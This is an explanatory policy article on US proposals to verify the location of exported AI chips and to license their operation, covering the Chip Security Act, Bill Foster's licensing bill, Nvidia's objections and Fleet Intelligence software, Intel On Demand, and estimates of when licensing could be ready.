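The committee's text requires companies to report to the Bureau of Industry and Security whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. They must also report evidence of tampering.

The chip keeps running throughout, as it would with a fail-open license. The report might lead to an investigation, and perhaps to a prosecution or a ban on further sales, but Infobae notes that the law would not let the government turn the chip off.

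An earlier draft went further by prohibiting features that could disable a chip's functions "without due process", according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. That wording might have allowed an issuer to refuse to renew a chip's license after a hearing. The draft also avoided any suggestion of a mandatory kill switch and postponed more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study.

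The assessment of stronger mechanisms in the March 2026 text appears to derive from that study. It is the most likely way for something like a chip license to become a legal requirement without another vote in Congress. But Commerce would first have to find the mechanism appropriate, and even then could choose not to require it.

#### Attaching it to the defense bill

Supporters of the Chip Security Act chose to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defense bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Senate's version included the act by November 11, 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). It also included two other bills on chip exports: the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more oversight of sales, and the Match Act, which would press allies to stop selling chipmaking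 equipment to China. The Trump administration had discussed the bills with lawmakers but not endorsed them.

Support grew that month because of a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys from Nvidia. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States on suspicion of smuggling chips to China. It says it complies with export control law.

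On December 3, Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval the three bills needed to enter the final defense package. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the talks, who also said the bills had changed little. The Chip Security Act was therefore likely to become law, but congressional leaders had not yet released the package and Congress had not passed it.

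### Foster's plan to stop unlicensed chips

Bill Foster, a Democratic representative from Illinois and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, originally wanted a stronger measure. In early May 2025 he described a planned bill that would make regulators write rules for tracking chips after their sale and would prevent chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed under export controls, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). The Commerce Department would have had six months to write the rules.

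To start up, a chip would have needed a way to check that an export license covered it. Reuters described this as more technically complex than verifying its location, and Foster said only that it was time to begin detailed discussions with chipmakers.

Ten days later, Foster and his colleagues had a bill that covered location but not the start-up lock. Support for the two ideas had been uneven from the beginning. Reuters quoted a Democrat and a Republican on the House committee on China who favored Foster's effort, and both praised location tracking without mentioning the lock.

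In November 2026 Foster said that he would introduce a stricter bill the following year, according to Infobae. It would require licenses to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its license before going online. The Democrats are due to take control of the House in January 2027, which should help him, but the bill would also have to pass the Senate.

Neither account of Foster's plans mentions an expiry date or a limited allowance, though the plan's value against smuggling depends heavily on whether it includes one. Requiring a permanent license would keep a chip from working if it were stolen before activation, but not the chips that the Malaysian shell company showed inspectors and then shipped to China, because the company could have activated them in Malaysia first.

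Checking the license again at every start-up would help, as long as the issuer could withdraw its approval. However, a smuggler could avoid the check for months by not restarting the chips. An expiring license would limit that time.

### The objections to kill switches

Nvidia set out its position in August 2025, in a post that rejects both backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and remote disabling. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* makes three main arguments:

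- **Security.** A built-in kill switch is a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. Nvidia's example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a way for the government to obtain the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it.
- **Trust.** The existence of the Clipper Chip's backdoor made users less confident in the systems that contained it. Nvidia expects a GPU kill switch to damage trust in American technology in the same way.
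- **Control.** A phone's remote-wipe feature is optional and the phone's owner controls it. Nvidia compares a GPU kill switch to a car dealer who keeps a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car.

Some of Nvidia's objections do not apply to expiring licenses. Nvidia describes controls that could disable a GPU remotely without its user's knowledge or consent. With an expiring license, the buyer could know about the restriction before paying, and the chip would stop when the license expired, without a remote command. Nvidia also lists game consoles, casino machines and self-driving cars among the products that contain its GPUs, but most licensing proposals concern data-center accelerators and would not affect these products.

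The security argument is harder to answer, because expiring licenses make every chip depend on the issuer's signing key. A quorum reduces the risk that the key is stolen or lost but doesn't remove it. The parking-brake comparison is also fair, because the issuer would keep some control over a product that somebody else had paid for.

China's government raised a similar concern as a buyer. In 2025 it questioned Nvidia over the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under US export limits. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, China's top cybersecurity regulator asked whether location features could act as backdoors giving the United States access to secure systems. Nvidia firmly denied that they could.

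This dispute supports the argument about trust. A government can discourage its companies from buying a chip without proof of a kill switch. TRT World reports that heightened scrutiny made analysts doubt that China would let its companies buy Nvidia's H200. Licensing would give foreign buyers a much better reason to worry than location checks do, because the published design would include the issuer's power to stop the chips.

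The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, arguing that the act's requirements were new and untested and might be impossible to meet, Infobae reports. The association has also said that mandatory tracking could be expensive, according to The Straits Times' *Tougher curbs on AI chip sales to China likely*.

### The supporters' reply

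Supporters of the bill answer that it doesn't force companies to use an untested technology. The CAIS Action Fund points out that the bill names no particular method and that the option of on-site audits protects data centers with no outside connection.

The CAIS Action Fund argues that location verification is ready. Working prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100, and software could add location data to the temperature and power readings the chips send out. Trade associations want proof that location checks work at a global scale before the law takes effect. The fund calls this a Catch-22, because the same associations oppose the deployment that would provide the proof.

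Two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations told Reuters that the company already tracks the location of its own AI chips for security. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the bill's requirements, but never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it. According to Infobae, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that having chips report their location was the cheapest of the bill's options.

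Even approximate locations would help investigators. Tim Fist, who co-wrote CNAS's first report on chip licenses, told Reuters that the Bureau of Industry and Security had no idea which exported chips to investigate first. Knowing which country each chip was in would let the bureau separate the chips that had very probably not been smuggled from those that needed a closer look.

The supporters have the stronger argument about location checks, especially since Nvidia has started to require them itself. But their evidence has little bearing on whether chip licenses would work. A location check only requires the chip to respond to a message, which an owner with nothing to hide has every reason to allow. A chip license has to stop the chip from working for an owner who may be trying to bypass the license.

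### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

On November 30, 2026, three days before Huang testified in the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The rule applies to neoclouds, which specialize in AI computing. The software verifies which chips they have and where the chips are, so that Commerce can audit them, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery to confirm that the chips are still there.

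Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. That is roughly half a percent of Epoch AI's estimate of the world's advanced AI chips.

The new requirement is a significant change, because Nvidia had presented the service as optional a year earlier. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what penalties it will impose. Nvidia could refuse to sell more chips to a provider that didn't comply, but the chips already in that provider's data center would keep working.

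#### Whether it can disable a chip

Nvidia's documents describe a tool that monitors GPUs but cannot stop or slow them. The customer installs a program on the computers that contain the GPUs, and the program sends readings such as power use, temperature and errors to an online dashboard.

When Nvidia first previewed the service, it wrote that the software could not modify a GPU's configuration or underlying operations. In its 2026 post announcing the general release, Nvidia described the agent as read-only and said that it makes no changes to the host computer's configuration. The commands in the agent's manual, *Usage*, scan for faults, report on the machine and connect it to the service. None of them disables a GPU or limits its speed.

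The agent connects a machine using a token supplied by the owner, and the service rejects the token if it has expired or been revoked. The manual describes this only as a failure to enroll, with no effect on the GPU. The token is a license to send data to Nvidia's dashboard, and a chip whose owner never obtains one works normally.

Nvidia has also said that its GPUs have no feature that would let it or anyone else disable them remotely, Wccftech reports. Anyone can check what the agent does, because Nvidia has published its source code. But the code doesn't reveal everything in the GPU's firmware, so outsiders have to take Nvidia's word for much of this.

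#### What it could contribute to licensing

The service already provides some of the information an issuer would want before renewing a license. It records how heavily each GPU is used and can run a daily attestation check through an Nvidia server.

But attestation works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, supports the monitoring features but not attestation. For those chips, Nvidia has weaker evidence that the readings come from a genuine, unaltered GPU.

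The owner can also stop the agent with one command and delete its credentials with another, after which it sends no more data. A cloud provider that wants to keep buying from Nvidia has a reason to leave the agent running, but a smuggler can remove it. To work as an expiring license, Fleet Intelligence would therefore need a license check inside the chip and a way to halt the chip.

### Intel On Demand as a precedent

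Chipmakers have been more willing to lock part of a product when doing so brings in money. Intel introduced Intel On Demand with its 2023 generation of Xeon server processors. Some shipped with built-in accelerators switched off, including those for encryption, compression and data analysis, and customers could pay to activate them.

Intel offered two ways to pay. A one-time activation unlocked a function permanently. Under the other plan, customers paid by how much they used the function, so the processor had to record its use. That record is similar to the meter in a chip license, though its purpose was billing.

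Intel On Demand is only weak evidence that customers would accept an expiring license for a whole AI chip. Its customers had a working processor even if they bought no activations, and those who bought a permanent activation did not have to worry about being refused a renewal later.

### How soon licensing could be ready

Estimates of how long chip licensing would take range from three months to nearly eight years, mostly because they measure different things.

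| Source | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Petrie (2024) | 3 to 6 months | Writing firmware for a proof of concept, then a sturdier version |
| CNAS (January 2024) | 18 months to 4 years | Developing chip mechanisms with the necessary security |
| Petrie and Aarne (2025) | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Adding flexHEG hardware to leading chips and waiting for older chips to lose their value |
| Ansari (April 2026) | No date; "requires R&D" | The technical maturity of metering, hardware-enforced licenses and off-switches |

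Petrie's estimate is the shortest because it covers only the engineering of a license check on existing hardware. It doesn't include the time to install the firmware on chips around the world, set up an issuer, or find out how well the check resists attack. CNAS's estimate is longer because it includes more of the security work, which matters most if the chip's owner is the attacker.

Petrie and Aarne estimate when the whole transition from older chips to new ones would end. If a manufacturer started work in January 2027, the transition would end between late 2030 and late 2034. If manufacturers waited for Commerce to require stronger mechanisms, and Commerce did so on the last date the March 2026 text allows, it would end between 2034 and 2038.

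Ansari's rating is consistent with all of these estimates, because a team could produce a proof of concept quickly and still need years of testing before anyone should rely on it against smugglers. The rating also covers mechanisms built into the hardware, which need more development than a firmware check does.

Passing legislation would probably take longer than engineering a first firmware version. The Chip Security Act took almost 19 months to get from introduction to the final defense package, even though it only deals with verifying where chips are. Foster's licensing bill would start that process again in 2027, with a much more controversial requirement.
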